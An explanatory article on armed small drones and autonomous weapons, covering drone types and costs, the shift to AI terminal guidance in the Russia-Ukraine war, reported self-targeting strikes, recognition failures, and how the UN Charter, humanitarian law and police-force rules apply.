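# Armed small drones and autonomous weapons: law, escalation and lethal response

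## What are armed small drones, and which bodies of law apply to them?

An armed small drone is an unmanned aircraft that carries explosives and that one person or a small team can launch. Many are converted from commercial quadcopters (four-rotor drones) or built from the same parts. A few insurgent groups flew them in the mid-2010s, and they now cause most of the casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine.

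No treaty deals with armed small drones by name. Whether someone may fly one at a person, shoot one down or fire on its pilot depends on older rules, written for states, soldiers and police officers. The law distinguishes between an attack made with a drone, an attack on a drone, and force against the people or the state behind it, though public argument often confuses them. For example, a police officer who may lawfully bring down a drone may have no right to shoot the pilot.

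### The main kinds

The most common armed small drone is the FPV ("first-person view") drone. Its pilot wears goggles that show live video from the drone's camera and usually steers it straight into the target. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, calls FPVs the "infantry" of Ukraine's drone force. Their weak point is the radio link, which an enemy can jam by drowning it out with a stronger signal. Since 2024, many FPVs have therefore used a hair-thin optical fibre to connect to the pilot instead. The fibre cannot be jammed, but it snags on trees, and its spool takes up weight that could have gone to the warhead.

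Other drones drop a munition and fly home. The smallest are camera quadcopters carrying a grenade. The heavy ones, such as the Ukrainian Vampire, fly mostly at night, because by day soldiers can see them and shoot them down with rifles. Since they come back, crews use the same aircraft to drop bombs, lay mines and carry food and water to cut-off trenches. People on the ground cannot tell from the aircraft's shape which of these tasks it is doing.

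One-way attack drones carry their warhead into the target and destroy themselves there. An FPV flown into a tank fits that description, but the term more often refers to drones with longer range. One example is the American-designed Hornet, which Ukraine flies against trucks far behind the front. The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* compares it with Russia's Lancet, which has a similar range and warhead but costs about $68,000, more than thirteen times as much as the Hornet. At the upper end is the Iranian-designed Shahed, which Russia builds as the Geran. It is large for a "small" drone and works much like a cheap cruise missile. Prices also depend on the maker. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Drone Revolution Is Forcing Europe to Rethink the Economics of War*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that an American company sold Taiwan 291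 long-range drones for over $1 million apiece, including training and support.

Small armed drones bear little resemblance to the aircraft that "drone" brought to mind for most of the 2000s. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* fact sheet describes an aircraft with a 20-metre wingspan that needs an airfield, a satellite link, a pilot and a second crew member to work the sensors. It fires missiles or drops guided bombs and returns to base. Each loss matters to an air force. Pandey, in *US Lost 45 MQ-9 Reaper Drones In War*, relays a Washington Post report that the United States lost at least 45 Reapers, about a quarter of the available fleet, in the war against Iran. At the lower of the prices in that report, one Reaper costs as much as some 85,000 basic FPVs.

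| Drone | Range | Payload or warhead | Price | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone | 15–25 km by fibre in January 2026; later reports of 40–50 km | a few kilograms at most | from $350 with a radio link | Molloy; Kyiv Independent |
| Vampire and similar heavy bombers | up to 40 km | up to 15 kg | about $20,000 | Molloy |
| Hornet (one-way) | up to 200 km | 5 kg | about $5,000 | Kyiv Independent |
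| Shahed or Geran (one-way) | hundreds of kilometres | tens of kilograms | $35,000–60,000 | Molloy; UNITED24 Media |
| MQ-9 Reaper | about 1,850 km | 1,701 kg | $30–50 million | U.S. Air Force; Pandey |

### How they spread

The Islamic State, the jihadist group that then held parts of Iraq and Syria, was the first to regularly use shop-bought drones as weapons. In October 2016 one of its drones, rigged with explosives, killed two Kurdish fighters who were examining it in northern Iraq. During the battle for Mosul that followed, its crews dropped grenades on Iraqi troops from quadcopters. The drones did little damage by the standards of that war, but they alarmed other armies because they gave a group with no air force a crude way to attack from the air.

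Ukraine now makes FPVs on an industrial scale. It ran short of artillery shells in late 2023 and filled part of the gap with FPVs. By Molloy's figures, seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022, and more than 500 companies made 4.5 million FPVs in 2025. This is a 900-fold increase, misprinted in the study as 900 per cent. For 2026, RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* gives an estimate by Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, of 8 to 9 million FPVs, excluding bombers, fixed-wing drones and interceptors. This is one man's estimate, but it is consistent with the 10 million drones of all kinds a year that President Zelensky claimed in July.

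Armed small drones have a visible effect on the battlefield, but it is hard to measure. According to Ukrainian General Staff figures reported by Rushton (2026) in *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*, 46,230 Russian soldiers were killed or gravely wounded in September, 32,739 of them (about 70 per cent) by drones. These figures are one belligerent's count of its enemy's losses, and Ukrainian units have a reason to overclaim because they earn points for verified hits, which they exchange for equipment. The defence ministry says it holds a video of every hit. Other estimates put the drones' share as high as about 80 per cent.

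Drones have spread well beyond that war. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation with a special role in the law of war, lists Sudan, Lebanon, Gaza, Syria and Yemen among the places where people arm them. The ICRC's *The rising threat of weaponised drones* (2025) says that the number of countries using drones almost tripled in five years, and that the number of armed groups doing so rose by more than 1,400 per cent. The second figure is probably so high partly because few armed groups used drones at the start, but the increase is clear.

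### The steps of an attack

In a drone attack on a supply truck, somebody first has to find the truck, usually with a surveillance drone that watches a road and sends video to a command post. Somebody then has to identify it as an army truck and not a farmer's. A commander, or a pilot acting under orders, decides to attack. The pilot steers a drone to the truck, and the drone either crashes into it or releases a munition above it.

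Software can take over part of every step. Object-recognition programs can pick out vehicles in hours of video without tiring, and can tell trucks from cars. They are less reliable when identification depends on context, because a truck that has begun to carry wounded men may look just as it did an hour earlier. People also struggle when the picture is bad. The ICRC's *Frequently Asked Questions* on drones points out that the cheap analogue cameras on many FPVs make it hard for a pilot to tell lawful from unlawful targets. Steering is the easiest step to hand over to software. The decision to attack is harder to hand over, because software does not weigh a case as a commander would. A person decides beforehand what counts as a target, and where and for how long the drone may look for one, and the program attacks whatever fits.

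The basic terms depend on whether a person or a machine performs each step. Under remote control, a person identifies the target, decides to attack and steers the drone all the way there over a live link. Enemies target that link. Jamming blocks a drone's radio or satellite signals, while spoofing feeds it false ones so that it miscalculates its position.

Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone over the last part of its flight to a target that a person has already chosen. During that part of the flight, the drone doesn't need a link to its operator, so jamming the link has no effect. *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, judges that Russian jamming has failed to keep up for this reason. Optical fibre also defeats jamming, and it keeps a person in control until impact. But the Kyiv Independent reports that a 50-kilometre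 spool, once about $300, now costs about $2,500, seven times as much as a basic radio-controlled FPV drone. This gives armies a financial reason to prefer software.

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can identify, select and engage a target without further human intervention. The ICRC's definition is similar, and states negotiating in Geneva have their own draft wording. Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on who or what selects the target, not on whether anyone steers it. Nobody steers a basic Shahed, but it is not an autonomous weapon because a person chose its target and its crew entered the coordinates before launch. If the crew instead sent it to patrol a road and attack the first tank its software recognised, it would be an autonomous weapon. The term "semi-autonomous", which both RSIS and the Kyiv Independent use for the Hornet, is little help here because it does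 not specify whether a person chose the particular truck before the software took over.

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, for instance by dividing an area between them or closing a gap when one is lost. A raid as large as Russia's launch of 1,567 attack drones at Ukraine on 13 and 14 May 2026 is not a swarm if each drone follows its own route regardless of the rest. A swarm is not necessarily an autonomous weapon either, because a person can choose each target and leave the software to work out the flight paths.

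### Three bodies of law

Lawyers had worked out which rules apply to armed drones before small ones became common. *Drones* (Piper, 2024), an article for the International Bar Association, cites a paper that Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, presented to the General Assembly in 2013. Heyns was mainly concerned with the American campaign of strikes on suspected terrorists, and argued that a lawful strike must satisfy the law on the use of force between states, humanitarian law and human rights law. His framework extends fairly easily to a $350 quadcopter, since none of these bodies of law depends on the size of the aircraft.

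The law on resorting to force governs whether one state may use force against another. Its main text is the UN Charter, which prohibits such force in Article 2(4) but makes two exceptions. The Security Council may authorise force, and Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". A state may also consent to another's operations on its territory. Force used in self-defence must be necessary and proportionate. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that only the gravest uses of force amount to an armed attack. On that view, a state may suffer an illegal use of force, such as a minor border shooting, without gaining the right to respond with military force. Some governments, including the United States, reject this distinction.

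The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, applies once fighting begins and binds both sides equally, whoever started the war. It governs wars between states and sustained fighting with organised armed groups. It contains no general ban on armed drones, and the ICRC treats them as legally comparable to weapons fired from a helicopter. Attackers must target only combatants and military objectives (distinction), call off an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage (proportionality), and take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. Within those limits, a soldier may kill an enemy soldier who is asleep, retreating or eating lunch, simply because that person is an enemy soldier. This permission ends when the enemy surrenders, is too badly wounded to fight or is captured. Drone pilots have the same duties as the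 pilots of crewed aircraft, however far they are from the battle.

Outside armed conflict, the law on police use of force applies. It consists of human rights law, above all the right to life, and each country's own statutes. Whether police may use force depends on the danger a person poses now, not on which side they belong to. The UN's Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms, adopted in 1990, allow police to shoot with intent to kill only when "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". If an arrest or a warning would be enough, the officer must choose that instead. Human rights law still applies during war, but on the battlefield the law of armed conflict largely determines which killings count as arbitrary under human rights law. Piper's article confuses the two when it attributes the duty to distinguish combatants from civilians to human rights law. That duty belongs to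 the law of armed conflict, since policing involves no combatants.

### One drone over one town

Suppose a quadcopter with something hanging beneath it hovers over a town a few kilometres from a border. The pilot is standing on a hill outside the town, in plain view of an officer with a rifle. The officer asks, "May we shoot?"

If the country is at peace and the pilot is a local man, the officer acts under police law. The officer needs authority under national law to bring the drone down, and must consider where it and whatever it carries will land. The officer may shoot the pilot if the drone is carrying a bomb, the pilot is about to drop it on the market, and nothing less will stop him in time. The officer may not shoot him if the object is a camera, or if the officer cannot tell what it is and nothing else suggests an attack. Once the pilot has landed the drone and put his hands up, the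 officer may no longer shoot him, even if the object was a bomb.

If the two countries are at war and the pilot is an enemy soldier, the drone is military equipment, and the town's defenders may destroy it whether it carries a bomb or a camera. They may also kill the pilot without warning him or asking what he meant to do next. The remaining questions are about other people, such as whether the wreck will fall on a school and whether the defenders could wait until the drone has drifted clear.

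In the last and hardest case, the countries are at peace, but the drone belongs to the neighbour's army and its pilot is across the border. Bringing the drone down over the town causes the least legal difficulty, since it had no permission to be there. Firing across the border at the pilot is a use of force on another state's territory, and under the Charter it needs an armed attack to justify it. Bombing the town hall may amount to an armed attack, but straying over the border because someone spoofed the drone's navigation almost certainly does not. If the town's garrison fires anyway and the two armies begin to fight, the law of armed conflict applies from that moment. The pilot then becomes a lawful target for the garrison's soldiers, even if their government broke the Charter by ordering them to shoot.

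## How much do armed drones already decide for themselves?

Most armed drones in use at the end of 2026 still attack targets that a person has chosen, but on a growing number, software steers the last stretch of the flight. Russia and Ukraine have both tried drones that choose their own targets, though there is no sign that either army uses them routinely. Much of the public evidence comes from companies that sell drones or from officials of a country at war, and figures from 2025 are often out of date.

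### Why jamming pushes armies towards autonomy

An FPV drone's radio link is usually weakest near the target. As the drone descends, trees, buildings and hills come between it and the pilot's antenna. Many vehicles also carry jammers, whose signal is strongest at close range. If the link is lost, a purely remote-controlled drone crashes or drifts off, while one with the right software can continue without the pilot.

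Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who flew FPVs with a Ukrainian team in late 2024 and early 2025, was "a bit disillusioned" by the experience, partly because jamming brought down so many of the drones. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, argues that terminal guidance has since largely solved the jamming problem. By Axe's account, short-range FPVs were the first to get it on a large scale, in 2025. Fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones, which hunt trucks up to about 240 km behind the front, followed in 2026.

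Armies have other reasons to want drones that fly without a link. Pilots have become prime targets, and a drone that needs no pilot puts nobody at risk of being targeted while flying it. It also emits no radio signal, which many drone detectors rely on. Guidance can also be cheaper than fibre. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a guidance module for about $50, a small fraction of the price of a long fibre spool.

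### Following a target and finding one

With terminal guidance, the pilot flies the drone until the target appears on the screen, then marks it. The software records the appearance of the marked patch of the image. In each new video frame, it searches for the best match, normally near the previous one, and the autopilot steers the drone towards it. The software doesn't need to identify the object, so the drone would follow a haystack if the pilot marked one.

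The software usually takes over late in the flight. *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (Litnarovych, 2026) cites a report that Ukrainian drones use it for the final several hundred metres. NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian manufacturer, gives a maximum of 2,000 metres for its system.

Searching an area is harder than tracking an object, because nobody has marked a target for the software. It must sort everything in the picture into categories such as "river", "military truck" or "person", which it has learned from thousands of example images. It then attacks whatever falls into a category on its list. This creates the risk that the software will select a wrong target itself, rather than just lose the right one as a tracking program can.

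Many systems fall between the two. The software searches and suggests a target, and the pilot approves it. One speaker in Мартищенко's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, a Ukrainian report from October 2026, praises software that draws a small square around a target a kilometre away that the pilot may not see. A pilot who approves an attack on something he cannot make out is mostly trusting the software.

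Whether a drone is an autonomous weapon can also depend on how its crew uses it on a given mission. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) cites a description by soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade of the Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a company owned by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Its software can recognise a particular target from a stored set, lock on and fly the drone into it, with or without a pilot.

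According to Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, the Hornet has an optical system for the "autonomous detection, tracking, and engagement of targets". Neither this technical description nor the label "semi-autonomous" shows how often a person chooses the target.

### How much guidance helps, and how many drones have it

The best-known figures come from *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by CSIS, a Washington research institute. It put the success rate of drones at 10 to 20 per cent under manual control and 70 to 80 per cent with autonomous navigation. A crew would need nearly seven drones on average for each hit at a 15 per cent success rate, but only one or two at 75 per cent. Breaking Defense (2025), reporting on the study that March, described the improvement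 as "three- or four-fold", which is at the low end of what those ranges imply.

The starting figure may be too low. Jajcay wrote that 43 per cent of his team's sorties hit the intended target, or 20 to 30 per cent if he included missions called off before launch because of weather, faults or jamming. If the starting figure is 43 per cent, guidance would less than double the hit rate. Makers' figures are no more reliable. The Fourth Law advertises an increase of "up to" four times, which is a best case, and a figure of over 70 per cent direct hits circulates for the Bumblebee. A hit rate also looks better if the maker counts only the drones that got close enough to lock on. Guidance almost certainly helps a good deal wherever jamming is heavy, but nobody has published a controlled comparison showing how much.

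Results in the field have clearly improved. Euromaidan Press' earlier report *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* noted that AI-guided drones could not yet hit moving trucks. According to Axe, they have been hitting them relentlessly since the spring of 2026. A defence source told Rozouvan in September that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, or about 110 a day.

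Neither army publishes the share of its drones that carry guidance, but one maker's output gives a rough idea. By early 2026, NORDA Dynamics had reportedly delivered over 50,000 guidance modules, enough for about one in ninety of the FPVs that Ukraine made in 2025. Even with several suppliers of that size, only a small minority of FPVs would have had guidance then. The share has probably risen since, and it is much higher among middle-strike drones.

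Guidance has also spread to interceptors, the drones that Ukraine flies into incoming Shaheds. Varenikova (2026) counts dozens of AI-assisted interceptions between November 2025 and June 2026. Ukrinform's *New Ukrainian drone system automates 95% of Shahed interceptions* describes a newer system that Ukraine has tested in combat in the Kharkiv region. The 95 per cent refers to the process from launch to impact, and an operator still selects the target and authorises the attack.

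### Strikes without a pilot

#### Libya, 2020

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. Many articles call it the first drone to have hunted people on its own. The claim goes back to a March 2021 report by the UN panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya. The panel wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops from General Khalifa Haftar's forces in 2020. It added that the autonomous systems could attack without a data link to an operator, "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

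An autonomous attack in Libya remains possible, but the panel's report does not establish one. The panel did not write that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. It gave no date, place or victim for any attack by one, and its "or" leaves open which weapon struck the convoys. It described what the Kargu-2 could do but gave no evidence that the crews had used it that way, and "remotely engaged" suggests, if anything, that somebody was at the controls. Wreckage could prove that a Kargu-2 had been there but not who or what had selected its target. The head of STM, the manufacturer, later said that the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button, though STM had an obvious interest in saying so.

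#### Chasiv Yar, 2024

In June 2026, a report emerged that Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers without human oversight in a test two years earlier. Ukrainian forces near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, switched the drones to an autonomous "Terminator mode", according to *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), which treats the report as unconfirmed. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) treats it as fact and gives the numbers as ten drones and at least two dead.

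The account relies on a Ukrainian drone maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who said of the chosen area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". If this is accurate, the drones were autonomous weapons. But they may not have been able to recognise soldiers, since a program that attacks anything moving in a field needs very little recognition.

#### Zaporizhzhia, 2026

The best-documented case is a Russian strike on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A Molniya, a cheap drone that looks like a model aeroplane, flew towards a petrol station, hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. According to Ukrainian investigators, commanders and drone experts cited in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), Russian operators programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, and once it was close, its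 software chose the exact target, most likely the propane tanks.

According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the drone that struck was one of a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The investigators found cameras and small Nvidia computers in the wreckage but no antennas. The computer in the drone that struck was not encrypted, and the investigators say it held terrain images for navigation and code showing which kinds of objects the software had learned to attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its Jetson Orin model.

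The photographs, however, show two other drones that failed to explode, not the one that killed. The missing antennas prove only that nobody was steering. A drone that navigates by terrain images and then homes in on an object a person marked before launch would leave much the same wreckage. The best evidence that the software made the final choice is the code, which Ukrainian officials have described but not published. The finding is still more likely right than wrong, because the details are specific and Ukraine had already recovered similar drones before the attack.

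If the investigators are right, the Molniya barely fits the definition of an autonomous weapon, because people chose the petrol station and the software chose only which part of it to hit. That makes it much more like a Shahed drone sent to preset coordinates than a machine that searches a city for people to attack. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the Molniya "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects".

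#### Crimea, 2026

Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says the country has carried out strikes in occupied Crimea with a drone that chooses its own targets and has no radio link to a pilot (Kramer, 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). Ukraine has not mass-produced the drone, and Meduza found no reports of deaths.

These cases so far fit what Ukrainian developers had predicted. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a drone developer for the National Guard who goes by "Walrus" said that both sides already had the capability but did not use it widely, and expected more use within 18 months. The article's headline is now out of date. However, operators still could not be fully replaced in September 2026, according to *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), an overview by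 the Ukrainian news agency УНН.

### What four countries are fielding

Ukraine has probably gone furthest in putting guidance into large numbers of weapons. The CSIS study describes how Ukrainian companies sell the guidance software separately from the aircraft, so units can add it to drones they already fly. Under Fedorov, the share of the weapons budget spent on drones and other new technology rose from 60 to 90 per cent. President Zelensky dismissed him in July 2026, which Fedorov says may slow the programme but will not stop it. Fedorov is an enthusiast, and his figures should be treated with caution. He credits drones with 95 per cent of Russian casualties at the front, while the General Staff's figure for September was about 70 per cent.

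Russia has used target-locking software on its Lancet drones since 2023. Ukrainian military intelligence said in June 2025 that a newer Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. The Molniya tests in Zaporizhzhia began in May 2026, according to Ukraine. The Nvidia computers in these drones cost a few hundred dollars. Nvidia does not sell them in Russia but acknowledges that resellers offer them widely, so export controls are unlikely to keep them out of Russian drones.

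The United States is reorganising its armed forces around drones, although it has far less experience of using small ones in battle. In July 2026 the Pentagon created a single manager for its unmanned offensive and defensive systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Vincent (2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*) describes as a way to bring the military's drone operations together. The army plans its own Futures and Autonomous Systems Command (Scanlon, 2026, *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*).

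The Pentagon wants to nominate a commander for the joint Autonomous Warfare Command by 7 January 2027 and begin initial operations by 1 October, according to a memo of 30 November described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. According to the memo, if Congress does not act, the secretary can delegate the powers he already has. Hegseth named the project Agincourt, after the battle in which English longbowmen beat armoured French knights.

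Despite its name, the command has a stated mission that is mainly to build and sustain large numbers of cheap unmanned systems. "Autonomous warfare" here also covers remotely piloted drones, and the plan is not evidence that American drones choose their own targets. Practice also lags far behind the plan. Ukraine was already using thousands of Hornets, an American-designed drone, against Russia when US Marines watched one take off at a demonstration in California.

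China is the hardest of the four to judge. It has not fought a major war since 1979, so there is no wreckage or strike footage to examine. In 2019 Mark Esper, then US defence secretary, said that Chinese companies were selling drones advertised as capable of fully autonomous lethal strikes. China displayed a range of uncrewed weapons at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, which showed that the hardware exists, but neither the parade nor the advertising shows how much the weapons can do on their own.

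### How recognition fails

Both armies in Ukraine set out inflatable or wooden vehicles as decoys. If a pilot marks a dummy tank, terminal guidance software will follow it. Software that searches for its own targets may be fooled by cruder decoys than a person would be. A pilot might notice that no tracks lead up to a tank or that it has not moved for a week, but a program that compares shapes will not detect this unless its developers built in a way to check.

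A tracking program can make mistakes even when nobody is trying to deceive it. It can switch from one truck to a similar one beside it, or lose its target behind a tree and lock onto a patch of road. The pilot can correct the error or steer away only while the link to the drone works, and armies buy this guidance for use when that link is lost.

A deeper problem is that a program learns from examples, and the battlefield may not resemble them. In 2021 a US Air Force general, Daniel Simpson, described an experimental program that had learned to spot a single missile from an oblique angle. When tested on several missiles seen from almost directly above, it was right about 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence score was 90 per cent. Snow, smoke, dusk or a new camouflage net can cause similar errors. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from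 June 2025, found that operators still had to modify or retrain their models for new or complex surroundings.

People can exploit this gap. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a Pentagon experiment in which engineers spent six days teaching a camera system to detect approaching Marines. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. The system had learned what walking people look like, and none of the Marines looked like a person walking. Recognition software has improved a lot since then, but an expendable drone carries a cheap computer, which limits the size of the model it can run.

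The deaths in Zaporizhzhia are only partly like these failures. Local air defence officials say that Russia has been aiming its test drones at petrol pumps and propane tanks, which are civilian objects, as well as at recruitment offices. If so, the software was searching for the kind of target its makers had trained it to find. The drone missed its target and hit a wall, but a direct hit on a propane tank might have killed more people.

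Some experts instead argue that future weapons should be required to carry AI. A shell or an unguided bomb falls on whatever is below, they say, while a drone with even mediocre recognition has some chance of avoiding the wrong target. The argument is plausible for shells but weaker for FPV drones, which self-targeting drones would most often replace, because an FPV has a pilot watching the screen. Comparing piloted and self-targeting drones would require figures on how often each hits the wrong target in the field, which neither Russia nor Ukraine publishes.

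## Is it lawful to arm a small drone with explosives?

A state's armed forces may generally arm small drones with explosives unless a treaty binding the state bans the particular munition. Armed groups must follow the same rules in battle, but their members usually commit a crime under their own country's law just by taking part in the fighting. Private persons and companies need official permission, as do American police, although the dispute over police drones is now more about Tasers and pepper spray than bombs.

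### Armed forces

No treaty bans armed drones, and the ICRC finds no ban in customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they regard them as binding. Every weapon must still pass two general tests, and armed drones as a class pass both.

A weapon must not cause unnecessary suffering, which means injury beyond what is useful for putting a soldier out of action. States have banned expanding bullets and blinding lasers largely for this reason. Whether an armed drone meets this rule depends on its payload rather than the aircraft, because a grenade wounds in much the same way whether a soldier throws it or a quadcopter drops it.

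A weapon must also not be indiscriminate by nature, which it is if nobody can direct it at a particular military target or limit its effects. The German V-2 rockets of 1944 would fail this test, because their crews could aim at London but not at a particular target within it. A hovering quadcopter easily passes. A bad camera makes unlawful attacks more likely, but the rules on choosing targets cover that problem, because it concerns how a crew uses the drone.

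Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, also requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances". According to the ICRC, reviewers first look for a specific treaty ban and then compare the weapon's normal or expected use with the general rules. They don't have to foresee every misuse. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) examines how the duty applies to weapons with AI.

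Russia and Ukraine are both parties to the protocol. The United States is not, though it has reviewed new weapons as a matter of policy since 1974. Michael Meier, who teaches law at Georgetown University, explains in the Lieber Institute's *Unleashing Drone Dominance* (2025) that the Pentagon does not believe customary law requires these reviews. The ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006) says the duty arguably binds every state. If the Pentagon is right, it could relax its reviews without breaking international law, but it still could not lawfully use a banned weapon.

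Only a minority of states have a formal review procedure. The UK government's *UK weapon reviews* (2016) describes a 2015 forum at which some states shared their methods.

### A shop-bought drone with a grenade

Ronald Alcala, a US Army lawyer who teaches at West Point, examines this case in the Lieber Institute's *Field-Modified Weapons under the Law of War* (2023). An army that buys a camera drone for reconnaissance has not bought a weapon, so it has nothing to review. Alcala cites a comparison by the scholars Jeffrey Biller and Michael Schmitt, who argue that putting a rocket launcher on an ordinary truck does not make the truck a "weapon system", because it was not designed for attacks.

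The comparison is weaker once an army adapts drones specifically to carry grenades. The US Army's definition of a weapon system includes the components that a weapon needs to operate, and a drone that carries a grenade to its target seems to fit. Even if it doesn't, dropping grenades from drones may be a new method of warfare, which Article 36 also covers. The combination therefore probably needs a review, which it should usually pass if the grenade is an ordinary one and the crew can place it accurately.

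Changes made in the field are harder to review because soldiers make so many of them. A unit might alter a munition one day and fly it the next. According to a report that Alcala cites, Ukrainian units shared their changes in chat groups and used them "with little oversight". Alcala would require a new national review only when a change alters the weapon's purpose or significantly alters its performance. Converting an ordinary artillery shell to scatter smaller munitions would require a review, but making a gun more durable or modestly increasing a howitzer's range would not.

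Alcala suggests that the military lawyers who already advise commanders in the field should decide whether a change requires a new review, since Article 82 of the same protocol requires states to make such advisers available. The national authority would still conduct the review itself. Meier goes further and wants American lawyers near the front to conduct the reviews, with help from the specialists in Washington.

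The experience of W. Hays Parks, who reviewed weapons for the US Army from 1979 to 2003, counts against both proposals. He reported no backlog, and in urgent cases involving a weapon his office had already reviewed, he answered orally and followed up in writing within a day or two. But Parks was not dealing with hundreds of drone models, many of which soldiers altered themselves. A central office could approve common combinations in advance, such as a particular class of drone with a standard grenade, and leave field lawyers to catch the exceptions. Field lawyers who conduct full reviews would face pressure from commanders who want to use the weapon that night.

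A state that skips a weapon's review breaches Article 36, but the breach doesn't make the weapon unlawful. A soldier who drops an ordinary grenade on an enemy trench does not commit a war crime just because the state skipped the review. A favourable review also doesn't make it lawful to attack a market.

### Fire, traps and bomblets

Several treaties restrict particular munitions, regardless of what carries them. The CCW, the UN convention under which states also discuss autonomous weapons, has one protocol on incendiary weapons and another on mines and booby-traps. Russia and Ukraine have accepted both protocols.

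The incendiary protocol covers munitions designed mainly to start fires or burn people. It does not cover an ordinary explosive that happens to set a house alight. In 2024 Ukrainian crews began using "dragon drones", which pour burning material onto tree lines where Russian troops are hiding. The protocol prohibits burning forests except where the trees conceal soldiers, so these attacks can be lawful. It also prohibits using air-delivered incendiary weapons against a military target located among a concentration of civilians, however valuable the target. The United States has reserved a right to do so where it judges that fire would cause fewer casualties than the alternatives.

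The protocol restricts incendiary weapons less when they are launched from the ground. A government could try to argue that a one-way drone launched by an infantryman counts as ground-launched, like a rocket, but that argument would fail for a drone that releases burning material from above.

The CCW's rules define a booby-trap as a device adapted to kill or injure somebody who disturbs an apparently harmless object or does something apparently safe. The Islamic State drone that killed two Kurdish fighters in 2016 as they examined it fits that definition. The rules allow some booby-traps against soldiers, but forbid attaching them to things such as corpses, toys, food or medical equipment. They also forbid portable objects made to look harmless and built to contain explosives. An FPV that fails to explode may be just as dangerous to a child, but it is not a booby-trap, because nobody adapted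 it to kill whoever finds it.

Drones can also lay mines. The ICRC treats a mine dropped by a drone as "remotely delivered", which brings in extra CCW duties, including recording where the mines fall and, where circumstances permit, warning civilians. The 1997 mine-ban treaty prohibits its parties from using anti-personnel mines at all. Russia never joined the treaty, and Ukraine, which did, announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty's operation, although the treaty has no provision for suspension.

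The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter small explosive submunitions. It also covers bomblets designed for release from a dispenser attached to an aircraft, so its parties could not avoid the ban by using a drone. A drone that drops several ordinary hand grenades one after another probably falls outside the definition. According to Meier, the New York Times has reported that Ukrainian soldiers adapt cluster munitions for drones. Ukraine, Russia and the United States have not joined the convention, so only the general rules apply to them. A soldier from a country that has joined could not lawfully do the same.

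The Chemical Weapons Convention lets police use tear gas against rioters but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. It may therefore be lawful for police to drop tear gas from a drone on rioters but unlawful for an army to drop it on soldiers in a trench, even though the army would be allowed to drop a fragmentation grenade on them.

### Armed groups

The law of armed conflict binds rebels as well as governments, because civilians and wounded soldiers need the same protection from both. An armed group may therefore use only the weapons that customary law and the applicable treaties allow. The Article 36 duty to review new weapons falls only on states.

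In a civil war, however, obeying these rules does not protect a rebel from prosecution. A government soldier who kills an enemy in a lawful attack has committed no crime. A rebel who drops a grenade on an army truck and harms no civilian has committed no war crime either, but a court may still convict him of murder or of possessing explosives. This gives rebels less reason to obey the law of war. A second protocol to the Geneva Conventions partly addresses the problem by urging, but not requiring, governments to grant the broadest possible amnesty when the fighting ends. Most lawyers read this provision as excluding war crimes.

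Members of a resistance movement fighting for one side in a war between states can sometimes qualify as prisoners of war. The traditional conditions include carrying arms openly. Kenneth Watkin, formerly Canada's top military lawyer, doubts that this condition fits drones well. In *Drone Warfare*, he cites a count of more than 65 armed groups that have drones.

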